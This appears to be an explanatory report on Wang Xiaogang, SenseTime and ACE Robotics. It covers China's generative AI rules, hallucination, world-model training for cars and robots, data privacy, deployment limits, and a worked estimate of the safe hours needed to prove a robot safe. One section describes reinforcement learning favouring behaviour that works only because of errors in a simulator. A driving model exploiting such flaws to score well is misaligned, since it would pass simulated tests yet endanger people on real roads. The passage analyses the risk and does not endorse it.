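# Wang Xiaogang on trustworthy AI, and SenseTime's ethics governance

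## Wang Xiaogang, SenseTime and China's rules for generative AI

Wang Xiaogang (王晓刚) is a computer scientist who co-founded SenseTime, a Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, and who chairs ACE Robotics, a company that develops AI models for robots. He became known for his work in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, and later led work on self-driving cars. He has made few public remarks about AI safety, and most of them concern how reliable cars and robots must be before people can use them. Chinese policymakers and companies discuss such questions as matters of trustworthy AI (可信), meaning AI that is reliable, secure, fair and accountable enough to be used.

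### Career and present posts

Wang earned his first degree in 2001 at the University of Science and Technology of China, in its class for gifted young students, according to SenseTime's *Corporate Governance*. He earned a master's degree from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 2003 and a doctorate in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2009. He told the South China Morning Post that he had been "a layman in AI" before an experience drew him to pattern recognition. CUHK describes him as a mentee of Tang Xiaoou, who set up its Multimedia Laboratory in 2001 and trained more than 100 students in the field. Wang returned to CUHK as an assistant professor in 2009 and has been a full professor since 2020. According to his company biography, his papers have been cited over 65,000 times.

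SenseTime came out of that laboratory. CUHK's *SenseTime* names Tang as the professor who started the company, and Wang co-founded it with him and other academics in 2014.

Wang's titles have changed recently, so older articles give outdated ones. SenseTime now lists him as co-founder, executive director, chief technology officer and executive vice president, and his main duty is to supervise the group's research team. He was chief scientist in mid-2025, but another co-founder, Lin Dahua, now holds that post. Wang was also chief executive of SenseAuto, the group's car division, in July 2025, when Zhang (2025) interviewed him for the business outlet Yicai in *Cars Will Fuel AI's Leap to Robots Once Internet Data 'Drained Dry'*. SenseTime's list does not mention that job, but this doesn't show that he has left it, because the list covers the group and SenseAuto may be run separately. TechNode's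 *SenseTime completes strategic restructuring to focus on AI cloud and vision* (2024) describes the car business as an independent entity with its own chief executive.

SenseAuto sells driver-assistance and cabin software to carmakers. Zhang reported that it began with a Honda partnership in 2017 and that by mid-2025 it was working with more than 30 carmakers, with its software in over 130 vehicle models and more than 3.6 million delivered vehicles. Its best-known research is UniAD, a single model that handles both perception (what is on the road) and decisions (what the car should do). Earlier systems mostly split these tasks and relied on hand-written rules. The UniAD paper won the best paper award at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, in 2023.

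ACE Robotics (大晓机器人, sometimes called Daxiao in English) dates from July 2025. Ant Group and SenseTime back the company, which raised more than $100 million in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters interview carried in Gulf Times' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). It supplies the "brain" for humanoid robots that other Chinese firms build. Its models are going into unmanned shops, hotels and instant-delivery warehouses. Wang said he planned to reach at least 1,000 stores within a year and 10,000 within two.

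Wang was still chairman when he spoke at a robotics developers' conference on 25 November 2026. In August he had told Reuters that robots would have their "ChatGPT moment" by the end of 2027, and that broad commercial use would take another four to five years. By November he expected rapid breakthroughs within a few months to a year and credited the recent progress of OpenAI's general-purpose Astra model, according to 金融界's *大晓机器人董事长王晓刚：具身智能“GPT时刻”将至，规模化关键在于四类产业角色协同* (2026).

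### From image recognition to generative AI

SenseTime's first business was software that identifies faces, vehicles and objects in pictures. In an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated in KrASIA's *SenseTime deepens its push into embodied intelligence with ACE Robotics*, Wang divided the company's history into three periods. In the first, people labelled images by hand, every application needed its own dataset, and the models were small and did not carry over from one task to another. In the second, large models learned from text, images and code on the internet, which let one model serve many industries. In the third, which he says is now beginning, AI gathers new data by acting in the physical world.

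Generative AI, which produces text, images, video or other content, quickly became SenseTime's main source of revenue. Its share rose from 34.8% in 2023 to 63.7%, or RMB2.4 billion, in 2024. The share reached 77.0% in the first half of 2025 (SenseTime, 2025) and 79.9% in the first half of 2026, according to *商汤上市以来首度盈利* (Yang Liang 杨亮, 2026). In its November update, SenseTime (2026) reported that total revenue rose 30.4% to RMB3.79 billion over the first nine months of the year, and that generative AI revenue grew faster.

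SenseTime (2026) reported in its interim results that computer vision still brought in about RMB500 million in the first half of 2026, some 17% of revenue, from more than 4,500 customers in over 20 countries and regions. The company also reported its first profit since listing, RMB620 million, which owed much to its investments. The Standard's *Chinas SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026) noted that a rally in AI-related assets had helped cover operating losses, and on the company's adjusted measure it still lost about RMB386 million.

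This shift matters for trustworthiness because the two kinds of product fail differently. When a recognition system is wrong, it usually picks the wrong answer from a fixed set, such as the wrong name for a face, and a tester can count the mistakes against a labelled sample. A generative system can produce an unlimited number of wrong answers, many of them fluent and plausible.

### The vocabulary

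Several of the words in this field carry more than one meaning, and translation into English hides some of the differences.

"Trustworthy" is the broadest of these terms. A face-recognition gate would be trustworthy if it rarely failed, resisted forged photographs, and worked equally well for people of different ages and skin colours, and if someone was answerable when it wrongly refused entry. A gate that met only the first condition would be reliable but not trustworthy.

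"Controllable" (可控) has three senses. The first is that a generator's output follows its input precisely. Wang meant this when he told Yicai that "the key to world models is precision and control." For example, an engineer enters a vehicle's path in three dimensions and the model produces the matching video. The second is that a system is used only in limited settings, as when a company puts a robot in a warehouse with a known layout but keeps it out of private homes. The third is that people can stop or correct a system, as a driver does by braking and taking back the wheel. Western writing on AI risk is mostly about this third sense, and uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. A product can be controllable in one sense but not the others. For example, a video generator may follow its instructions exactly but have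 no limits on where people use it.

The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protecting against attack or disorder). In *王晓刚回应“机器人大脑原地踏步”论*, Wang Di (王迪, 2026) summarised Wang Xiaogang's view that robots need very high 安全性 in homes, meaning safety from accidents. The 安全评估 that Chinese regulators require of a public chatbot is a security assessment, and much of it concerns prohibited content.

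Hallucination is plausible model output that is false or departs from the material the model was given. For example, a chatbot hallucinates if its summary of a contract includes a termination clause that the contract does not contain.

A world model predicts how a scene will change, and developers use it to simulate situations and to train or guide vehicles and robots. According to Wang Di's summary, Wang Xiaogang said its main feature is that it can keep predicting future states and so estimate what may happen in the seconds after an action. For example, it can use the path of a car swerving across a lane to generate camera footage of a near-collision, without a test driver having to stage one.

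Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. One component is ACE-Brain-0.6, a model that ACE Robotics released in October 2026. It identifies objects, locates them in an image and works out where a robot can interact with them, according to TechNode's *SenseTime co-founder's ACE Robotics releases model for robot spatial perception* (2026).

Engineers grade car automation by level. At Level 2, the system may steer and brake on a motorway, but a person must supervise throughout and be ready to act. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi confined to mapped districts of one city, needs no supervision within defined conditions. Level 4 is in commercial use. The Chinese company WeRide had about 3,400 Level 4 vehicles worldwide at the end of July 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *WeRide reports 73% rise in H1 2026 revenue* (2026). Wang has applied the scale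 to household robots, which he thinks will have to move up through similar levels.

### The rules on generative AI

China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they have been in force since 15 August 2023.

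Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information or have another legal ground for using it. Providers must also take effective measures to improve the quality of the data and increase its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. For hand-labelled data, Article 8 requires them to set clear labelling rules, train the labellers and spot-check the results.

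Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its content more accurate and reliable. This duty is weaker than many summaries suggest. The draft of April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no provider of a language model could have met, since every such model hallucinates at times. The final text therefore requires effort and improvement, and an isolated false answer does not by itself breach it. The rules on illegal content are stricter. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers such content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. Article 4 also forbids content that endangers national security or undermines state power, and it requires adherence to "core socialist values".

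Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". In practice this covers chatbots open to the general public, and providers have needed clearance before launch. SenseTime was among the first companies to open a chatbot to the public under the new rules, launching SenseChat on 31 August 2023.

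China's cybersecurity standards committee described what the assessment involves in TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024. The provider samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks on the document's list concern politics, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. The list includes inaccurate and unreliable content only for uses with high safety needs, such as automatic control and medical information. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

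The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which came into force on 1 September 2025 with a mandatory technical standard, made labelling a detailed obligation. Providers must attach a visible or audible label to generated content that could mislead people, and must write a hidden one into the file's metadata. The labels identify the content's origin but do not indicate whether it is accurate. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label. They must mark an item as AI-generated if they find the label, as possibly generated if it is missing but the uploader declares the item synthetic, and as suspected if they only detect traces of generation.

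An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, gave that national statute its first article on AI. The article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets general policy, while the rules above set providers' specific duties. Under separate measures on ethics review, a committee checks a project for ethical risk and can require changes or refuse approval.

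The generative AI rules clearly cover SenseTime's consumer products, such as its video generator Seko and the Kapi series of assistants, which has 45 million cumulative users by the company's count. Much of Wang's field appears to fall outside the rules. A world model that engineers use in-house to make training footage is not offered to the public, and a robot's control model produces movements rather than text, images or video. The relevant safeguards for those systems are vehicle and product safety rules and any limits the developer sets for itself.

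### What Wang has left on record

Wang's public statements are interviews, conference talks and panels, and product presentations. The longest are the 36Kr and Yicai interviews. Most of the others are short, including the Reuters interview, his answers to reporters at the World Robot Conference in August 2026, and his developers' conference talk in November. The large body of academic work under his name is about computer vision. There is no known essay, paper or policy proposal by him devoted to AI safety.

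These texts differ in how closely they preserve his words. Reuters and Yicai print direct quotations in English. KrASIA's question-and-answer interview is edited, condensed and translated, so the wording of any one sentence is weak evidence for a fine distinction. Wang Di and 金融界 mainly paraphrase. In nearly all of this material, Wang Xiaogang is explaining a business to customers, investors or the trade press, and safety comes up when it bears on whether a product is ready to sell.

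## Reliability: hallucination, data and simulation

Wang argues that developers have nearly used up the internet as a source of training data, that models trained on it have no real understanding of physics or cause and effect, and that machines relying on these models will be brittle and unsafe. He proposes recording new data in the physical world and simulating events that are too dangerous to record, such as near-collisions.

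### The case against internet data

In July 2025 Wang told Zhang that the value of internet data "has largely been exhausted, reaching a bottleneck". That December he said that once developers have mined the intelligence in text and images, "there is no more to extract", according to TMTPost's *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI* (2025).

Language models are still improving, even though developers may well have little new text left to collect. The general-purpose models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025, partly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Zhang compared SenseAuto's method to the way the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to overcome a shortage of language data. If the comparison holds, developers can get round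 the shortage without turning to the physical world. Wang's later remarks are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a dead end. In August 2026 he described language models as a great success in the digital world, according to Wang Di, and in November he credited OpenAI's Astra model with speeding up robotics.

ACE Robotics still relies heavily on the internet, a source of data that Wang calls largely exhausted. Kairos, its world model for robots, was trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded human activity and several million hours of internet video, according to a promotional article, 中华网's *生成预测四大权威榜单第一！开悟世界模型确立具身智能世界模型新标杆* (2026).

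Wang's claim about physics is better supported. He told TMTPost that robots "will never understand the real physical world by reading articles or looking at pictures", and video generators make mistakes that a small child would notice. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated dog that loses its collar as it runs behind a love seat, and the love seat then becomes a sofa. Ordinary video also does not record force or touch. At a forum that ACE Robotics ran in Shanghai in July 2026, Wang graded training data by how much it reveals about the results of actions. His top grade includes three-dimensional force and touch, recoveries from failed attempts, and settings that vary unpredictably, according to 雷峰网's *WAIC 2026 世界模型「六小龙」巅峰论坛，求解物理 AI 从「理解」到「执行」开悟时刻* (2026).

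Still, recording the physical world does not by itself solve the problem. The economist Thomas Sargent told the same forum that AI can learn from what happens repeatedly but may learn nothing about events that are rare, or that nobody has yet seen or tried. That applies to large collections of kitchen footage as well as to web pages.

"Brittle" and "unsafe" are TMTPost's paraphrase, describing machines that learn only from virtual data. Taken literally, the warning also covers simulated data, which Wang's own remedy uses heavily. He has also addressed a cause of unreliability that has little to do with the source of the data. In 2024 an interviewer suggested to him that large driving models perform very well at their best but unpredictably at their worst. Wang replied, in KrASIA's *SenseAuto’s end-to-end AI model push*, that hand-written rules must serve as a fallback at first and that stronger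 models will need fewer of them. He added that ChatGPT applications also have many fallback rules.

### Training a car in simulation

UniAD, SenseAuto's 2022 driving model, is an end-to-end system that takes in camera images and outputs the car's future path. Developers usually train such systems by imitation, adjusting the model until its output matches what good human drivers did. This takes millions of high-quality clips, and the resulting model tends to drive only about as well as the people it imitates. Wang told Zhang that perhaps only 1% of the data from human driving is useful for training, and that choosing it is highly subjective. An hour on an empty motorway adds very little to training, and more useful events such as near-collisions are rare.

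In early 2025 SenseTime announced R-UniAD, which adds reinforcement learning. Wang described three stages of training, according to 42HOW's *商汤新自动驾驶技术能超越人类吗* (2025):

1. A large driving model in a data centre learns the basics by imitation, from a relatively small set of examples.
2. The model then practises inside Kaiwu, SenseAuto's world model. It chooses a path, Kaiwu generates the scene that would follow, and a reward function (a formula that scores driving) rates the outcome. Over many attempts, training shifts the model towards behaviour that scores well.
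3. Engineers distil the result, which means that they train a smaller model to reproduce the large one's behaviour and install the smaller one in the car.

Wang gave the example of a difficult traffic scene that drivers get through in only about 10% of good human driving data. Starting from a single picture or a very short clip, the model can try the scene repeatedly in simulation and find several ways past. He thought this could make the data for such a scene 10 to 100 times more useful. SenseTime estimated that the method cuts overall data needs by a factor of ten, but Wang would not confirm an exact figure and said it needed more practical validation.

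This method explains why Wang emphasises "precision and control". The generated video has to match the path the engineer entered, because the driving model learns from the video as if it were real. During reinforcement learning, the generated scene must also respond correctly to each action. If the car brakes but the scene continues as if it hadn't, the reward function will score the wrong behaviour. In an interview with Gao Yang (郜阳, 2025) for the Xinmin Evening News, Wang said that engineers can control Kaiwu's scenes down to individual elements, and that the model understands physical laws and traffic rules.

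Wang acknowledged to 42HOW and other outlets that a model inevitably loses some ability when engineers distil it into a smaller one for a car, and said that the priority in the car was to secure basic functions. The model that drives therefore differs somewhat from the one trained in simulation, and a good score in the data centre is weak evidence of safety on the road unless engineers also test the smaller model in simulation and in real traffic.

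Other companies have taken up the approach. At the 2026 Beijing motor show, the chief executive of Momenta, a Chinese rival, announced that the company's reinforcement learning world model had entered mass production, according to S&P Global's *Auto China 2026*. Carmakers are evidently willing to buy such systems, but sales don't show how often cars using them crash.

### What counts as a world model

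Many companies now use the term "world model", and Wang wants a stricter definition. He told 36Kr that a world model must be able to understand, generate and predict (interview published in English in Cheng, *Why world models alone will not solve robotics’ deployment problem*, 2026). By understanding, he means breaking a complex task into steps and judging whether an action has succeeded, failed or partly succeeded. Generation and prediction concern what the world will look like next, given what the machine does. A video generator does not meet this definition because it lacks an understanding of physics and space. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements, does not meet it either, because it cannot generate possible futures.

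Understanding matters most for reliability, because a robot that cannot tell it has failed cannot correct itself. Liu Lishan (刘俐杉, 2026) described a demonstration of Kairos 3.1 in which a robot failed to open a fridge with three fingers. The system attributed the failure to a lack of force, simulated several other movements and succeeded with four fingers, without human help. This is useful, but the first failure was harmless and the robot could try again. Wang told the July forum that misjudgments in the physical world can cause irreversible losses. When a movement could knock over an elderly person, the robot's prediction has to be right before it moves, because noticing the mistake afterwards is not enough.

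### When the simulation is wrong

The main objection to training in a world model is that the world model can hallucinate. Suppose it consistently makes cars stop too quickly on wet roads. A driving model trained in it will learn to brake late and will pass every simulated test, but it will crash on real wet roads. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulation.

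Current world models "frequently hallucinate", according to *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026; the co-author is Xiaolong Wang, not Wang Xiaogang). The models' predictions still look smooth while drifting away from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang proposed that the errors cluster where the training data contains few examples of a given situation and action. To test this, they assembled 427 hours of data on 210 tasks, with a record of the true actions and rewards and with live simulators for comparison, and trained a 350-million-parameter model. They conclude that measures of how well the data covers a situation can reveal hallucination, and that collecting more data where coverage is thin can reduce it.

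If they are right, world models are most likely to get dangerous driving scenes wrong, because those scenes are rare in real data. This is awkward for Wang Xiaogang, since developers want simulated driving mainly for such scenes. Hansen and Wang could fill their gaps from live simulators, but developers cannot collect real near-collisions on demand. In the same issue of the Xinmin Evening News as Wang Xiaogang's interview, Fan Rui, who researches machine perception at Tongji University, said that even simulation and road tests together cannot cover every rare case, such as a child chasing a ball into the road. In robotics, a June 2026 competition with 526 teams put models on real robots because of similar doubts that success in simulation would carry over, according to eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* (2026).

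Wang has addressed parts of this objection. He told 42HOW that generated video must be accurate as well as attractive, and that SenseTime had long worked on making its simulations obey physical laws and traffic rules. He told TMTPost that realistic images are not enough, and that a model has to predict the physical result of an action such as pushing an object or opening a door. His plan to collect far more real data also fits Hansen and Wang's diagnosis. But these statements describe what a good simulator should do, and none includes a measurement of how often Kaiwu's scenes depart from reality, which a carmaker or regulator would need.

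Part of the problem is that the field has no agreed way to evaluate world models. Wang told Cheng that so many products can call themselves world models "because there is no evaluation system for world models yet", giving long and complex tasks as an example. Taken literally, this is too strong. Tsinghua University, Peking University and others had already launched WorldArena, a benchmark for the world models that robots use, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026). ACE Robotics was itself advertising first place in four benchmarks that month. On one of them, which sets two-armed robots 50 tasks, Kairos succeeded 96.1% of the time, the best result of any system but still a failure in roughly one attempt in 25.

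The field lacks a common standard that tests the right things. Tao Dacheng, chief scientist of ACE Robotics, complained at the July forum that many rankings still reward picture quality, length and consistency, which are criteria for judging films. A generator could score well with a video of a robot carrying a cup of water whose surface never moves, although real water would splash. Speakers at the forum proposed nine criteria, including whether a model can predict the result of an action that nobody took, and whether real robots succeed at their tasks when they use it. A new benchmark, Physical IQ, which covers several types of robot and task, was also launched there. Because ACE Robotics ran the event and sells a model that would appear in such rankings, results from independent laboratories will carry more weight.

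### Hallucination in language models

Wang has said little in public, in Chinese or in English, about the false answers that chatbots give. He did not discuss them in his interviews with Zhang and with 36Kr in June 2026. His one relevant remark at the July forum, as paraphrased by 雷峰网, was that a digital model's mistakes affect only the text and pictures it generates, whereas a physical system's mistakes do real damage. The contrast is fair for a badly drawn picture, but people also act on text. For example, SenseAuto's health assistant, which went into a production car in March 2025, could hurt someone by giving a wrong answer about a symptom.

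The best evidence on SenseTime's language models comes from the University of Hong Kong, whose business school published a test of 37 Chinese and American models on 9 September 2025. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, describes the test, which was in Chinese and scored two kinds of error separately. Factual hallucinations contradict the real world. The researchers tried to provoke them by asking for precise information such as academic references, planting false facts in questions, and giving instructions that clashed with known facts. One question complained about using an iPhone in 2000, before the iPhone existed, and a model failed if its answer accepted the premise. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or from a text the user supplies. The tasks used to test for these included writing a short passage with the character for "tree" exactly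 three times, and judging a statement solely from an attached article.

Jiang and colleagues gave these scores, where a higher number means fewer hallucinations:

| Model | Factual | Faithfulness | Overall | Rank of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking mode) | 72 | 100 | 86 | 1 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, the best Chinese model | 57 | 88 | 73 | 7 |
| SenseTime SenseNova V6 Pro | 41 | 76 | 59 | 23 |
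| SenseTime SenseNova V6 (reasoning) | 37 | 64 | 51 | 30 (joint) |

SenseTime's models were in the lower half and were weakest on facts. The company's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, did worse than its ordinary one. Jiang and colleagues concluded that reasoning models generally did well, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Grok 3 also scored below their ordinary counterparts.

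Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Every faithfulness score is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 equally weighted questions, so a single answer could move a model several places. The gap between SenseNova and the leaders is too wide for this to explain. The test covered models from mid-2025 and is not a reliable guide to SenseTime's current ones. It is relevant to Wang's work at the time because SenseAuto's cabin assistant used a SenseNova V6 model, though not necessarily a version that the university tested.

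### Data from cars and people

Running a model in the car helps with a different problem, data security. Wang told Gao Yang in April 2025 that SenseAuto's software sorts requests by intent and sends each one to the car's own computer or the cloud, with the car handling 80% of tasks. He said this made responses fast, safe and reliable and protected people's privacy. The reasoning holds for requests handled in the car, since a conversation that never leaves the car cannot leak from a distant server, and the assistant still works in a tunnel.

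The 80% is a company figure, and it counts tasks rather than personal information. A car could handle every request to open a window locally and still send the most revealing conversations to the cloud. The figure also doesn't cover training. Wang told KrASIA in 2024 that once a model of car is on sale "data flows back", and that SenseAuto works with carmakers to clean and select it. Local processing also has motives other than privacy. 42HOW's *How Will 'Sage Box' Transform Future Smart Cars?* presents SenseTime's newer in-car product, shown in Beijing in 2026, as a response to limited computing power and running costs.

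Privacy is a greater concern with robots because Wang wants them to learn from people's daily lives. ACE Robotics fits people with cameras, motion sensors and touch-sensitive gloves and records them as they cook, clean and handle objects. 千龙网's *中国世界模型公司都在做什么* (2026) describes one of its datasets, which covers 50 participants in two real homes and combines video, movement, touch and sound. The company told 36Kr in June 2026 that it had expanded its training data to one million hours, but its promotional article of the same month gave a figure of 100,000-odd hours of human activity. The two figures seem inconsistent unless they count different things. Wang's target is ten million hours by the end of 2027.

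Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand, objected to this kind of collection at the Boao Forum in March 2026, on a panel where Wang also spoke. She said that people in the industry talk about data as an abstraction, when individuals produce it by living their lives, and that using it without a proper licensing or consent process is an ethical problem. She wanted robotics to flourish, but on the basis that "we are not moving beyond what we give consent to occur", according to The Star's *Are humans becoming data for robots?* (2026). The article reported no reply from Wang and quoted him only on using world models and simulation to speed up progress.

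Someone who wears a recording glove at least knows about the recording. Shipley's objection applies more strongly to other people in the room, people in the internet videos, and employees. Wang told Cheng that companies in the industries where robots will work can collect data on their own sites and earn money from it immediately. A shop worker whose employer sells such recordings may find it hard to refuse to be recorded. TMTPost's account of Wang's plans noted that collecting behavioural data on this scale requires new ethical frameworks, but did not report what he thought they should contain.

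## Control: limited settings, human decisions and Western concerns

While robots remain unreliable, Wang's main safeguard is to limit where they work. He wants them in shops, hotels and warehouses first. Private homes would follow once robots have a safety record and the law is clear about who is responsible for an accident.

### Why a home robot needs Level 4

Wang made this argument in March 2026 at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in Hainan, using the levels of car automation. He argued that a home robot needs Level 4 because it cannot rely on the constant supervision that Level 2 requires. Level 4 requires proven safety and settled liability, for instance through insurance, and he argued that robots can prove their safety in business settings first. This account comes from a news aggregator's paraphrase, so it conveys his reasoning more reliably than his wording.

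He has repeated most of the steps since. In July, according to *大晓机器人王晓刚* by ITBear (2026), another aggregator, he said that robots should first pass safety validation in business settings with a restricted work area. He also said that legal questions, such as who is responsible for an accident, had to be resolved before robots moved into homes. In August, according to Wang Di's summary, he called the home a completely uncontrolled environment, where robots come close to old people and children and any mistake could hurt someone. He added that privacy makes remote supervision hard to use there.

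The claim about supervision is convincing. Owners could watch the robot themselves, as drivers watch a Level 2 car, but they would gain little from a machine that needed watching, and a frail person might be unable to stop it. Attention also fades. Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) and colleagues (2026) note in a Fudan University report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, that a highly reliable driving system makes the driver who is supposed to take over less alert.

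Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan and co-founder of Voxel51, makes much the same case in the United States. Waymo has staff who help its robotaxis with situations the cars have trouble handling. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Corso (2026) argues that adding another person is not a solution in the home, where robots already expose private life to outside observers.

Waymo's practice also shows a gap in Wang's argument, which rules out an operator who watches all day but not one who helps occasionally. Waymo's cars drive without constant supervision and get human help when they need it. A home robot could similarly stop when it is unsure and open a video link only if the resident agrees, which would reveal far less than continuous monitoring.

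### The boundaries of the technology

In his June 2026 interview with 36Kr, Wang explained how he had approached large customers while the technology was immature. In the English version that Cheng prepared, he said it was important "to find the boundaries of the technology", meaning what current software and hardware can do, and to choose settings that match. He said consumer settings have weak rules and many unstructured situations, whereas business settings are controlled and "can ensure safety".

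A controlled setting helps, though "ensure" is too strong. A warehouse manager can fix the layout of the shelves, keep the public out, train staff to stay clear of the robot's arm and put a stop button within reach. These measures reduce the danger without improving the robot, and confining the robot also makes it easier for people to stop it.

In the same interview, Wang said that in a consumer setting "such as Level 4 autonomous driving, your technology cannot have boundaries". This fits badly with the usual definition of Level 4, which restricts the car to set conditions, such as certain districts or weather. A car that could drive anywhere without supervision would be Level 5. The interview is condensed and translated, so he may have meant that people who buy a car or a robot expect to use it wherever they like, and that the maker cannot choose the conditions for them.

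Even on that reading, robotaxis are a counterexample, because they carry members of the public at Level 4 and the operator decides where they go. A home robot could have limits too, such as working only in the kitchen, keeping away from the stove, and stopping whenever a child comes within two metres. Corso recommends that developers progress this way, solving one household problem at a time, as carmakers did when they moved from cruise control to lane following. If he is right, some robots could safely enter homes well before they can handle everything that happens there.

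Wang's order of deployment also makes commercial sense. He told Wang Di that an operator in instant retail, which delivers small orders quickly from local stores, can recover the cost of a robot in six months to a year. He also prefers settings a company can copy across the country. A firm with no interest in safety might well start in the same places, so the choice of warehouses is weak evidence of caution. Other executives at Boao proposed a similar order. Liu reports in *Android Breakout Moment Could Take Two to 10 Years* that Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said homes may be the "final step" and robots might not be widely used there within a decade.

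### How many safe hours would be enough

Proven safety needs a number, and Wang has not publicly proposed one. The following example is an illustration and does not come from him. Suppose that a regulator wants evidence that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours of work. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

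e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

Lowering the bound to one per million hours therefore takes 3 million hours without a serious injury, equivalent to 1,000 robots each working ten hours a day for 300 days. A single serious injury would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Wang's plans could produce a fleet of this size. He told Wang Di that several thousand robots might be working regularly in shops, hotels and similar places in 2027. Keeping them running could be harder. In the 36Kr interview he said that robots today "run into issues after working for only a few hundred hours", so a typical machine might break down several times before it reached 3,000 hours. A breakdown is usually harmless, but repairing or redesigning a robot can change how it behaves.

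New software raises the same difficulty. ACE Robotics had released version 3.0 of its Kairos model by June 2026 and showed version 3.1 in July. Strictly, the calculation applies to one version in one set of conditions. If a new version moves the arm differently, the developer must either start counting hours again or show that the old ones still apply.

Remote operators complicate the count further. In November Wang described robot operators as an overlooked part of the industry. They monitor machines from a control room, steer them remotely and promptly take over when needed, according to 金融界. A fleet with such operators may build up 3 million clean hours because people keep stepping in. That record would show that the robot and its operator are safe together, but Wang's argument for Level 4 assumes that the operator will be absent from the home. The hours would be evidence about an unsupervised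 robot only if the company logged every takeover and counted each one that prevented an injury as a failure.

One injury per million hours may not be good enough either. If a million households each used a robot for two hours a day, that rate would mean about two serious injuries daily. Corso wants home robots to work safely and efficiently 99.999% of the time, because one mistake could mean a burner left on or a missed pill. His figure is hard to compare with an injury rate, since most failures hurt nobody, but it is far stricter than the industry's targets for usefulness. For example, Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, would consider it a breakthrough when robots can do about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place.

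### Whether the evidence carries over to homes

The calculation also assumes that future hours will resemble past ones, which is the weakest part of the case for using warehouses as a test site. Wang Xingxing said in August 2026 that many AI models succeed almost 100% of the time in a fixed setting after enough training there, but that their success rate falls very noticeably when the objects or surroundings change (吴, 路 and colleagues, 2026, *2026世界机器人大会 专题*). Cao Peng, who runs the cloud business of the retailer JD.com, said at the same conference that robots come close to human workers in cost and efficiency on some standard tasks, but that companies cannot repeat that success in more complex settings (Yin Xining [尹希宁], 2026, *这届机器人从舞台炫技走向“上岗打工”*).

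Both men were talking about whether robots finish their tasks, and safety may not fall at the same rate. A robot can fail to fold an unfamiliar blanket without harming anyone. Close contact with people is the greater concern, and Wang Xiaogang said at Boao that sensors handle it poorly. Robots also get little practice at it in a warehouse. If the robots in the example spent 1% of their time within reach of a person, that would be only 30,000 of their 3 million hours. The upper bound for those hours would be one serious injury per 10,000 hours, a hundred times higher than the bound for all 3 million.

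Wang's choice of settings partly addresses this. He told Wang Di that he favours shops and hotels because their tasks are varied and closely related to housework. Hotels are a better test than sealed warehouses because guests, some of them children, have not been trained to keep clear. Data from a hotel corridor would still be of little help with tasks such as lifting someone out of a bath.

By November Wang thought that general-purpose models had changed the outlook. With their help, he said, robots can explore a new task for themselves and learn it from a few examples. If so, robots will become useful in homes sooner, but proving that they are safe could become harder, because a robot that keeps learning moves further from the behaviour its developers tested. In August he had looked forward to "surprises", meaning robots doing things that nobody had specifically taught them. Such surprises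 are welcome in a demonstration, but a home robot would need firm limits on force, speed and distance that apply whatever it has learned.

### Liability and insurance

When a person supervises a machine, part of the responsibility for an accident can fall on that person. A Level 4 robot has no supervisor, so the law has to place the responsibility elsewhere. Wang divides the industry into developers of general models, companies such as ACE Robotics that supply the robot's "brain", hardware makers, and operators, which suggests that assigning responsibility will be hard. If a robot knocks over a resident, the cause could be a bad plan from the general model, an error in the control model, a worn joint, or an operator who reacted too slowly.

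The Fudan researchers warn that when so many parties are involved, each can blame another and leave the victim without a remedy. They recommend a clear chain of responsibility, activity logs, and audits. Logs are especially important for robots, because without them investigators may be unable to tell which part of the system failed.

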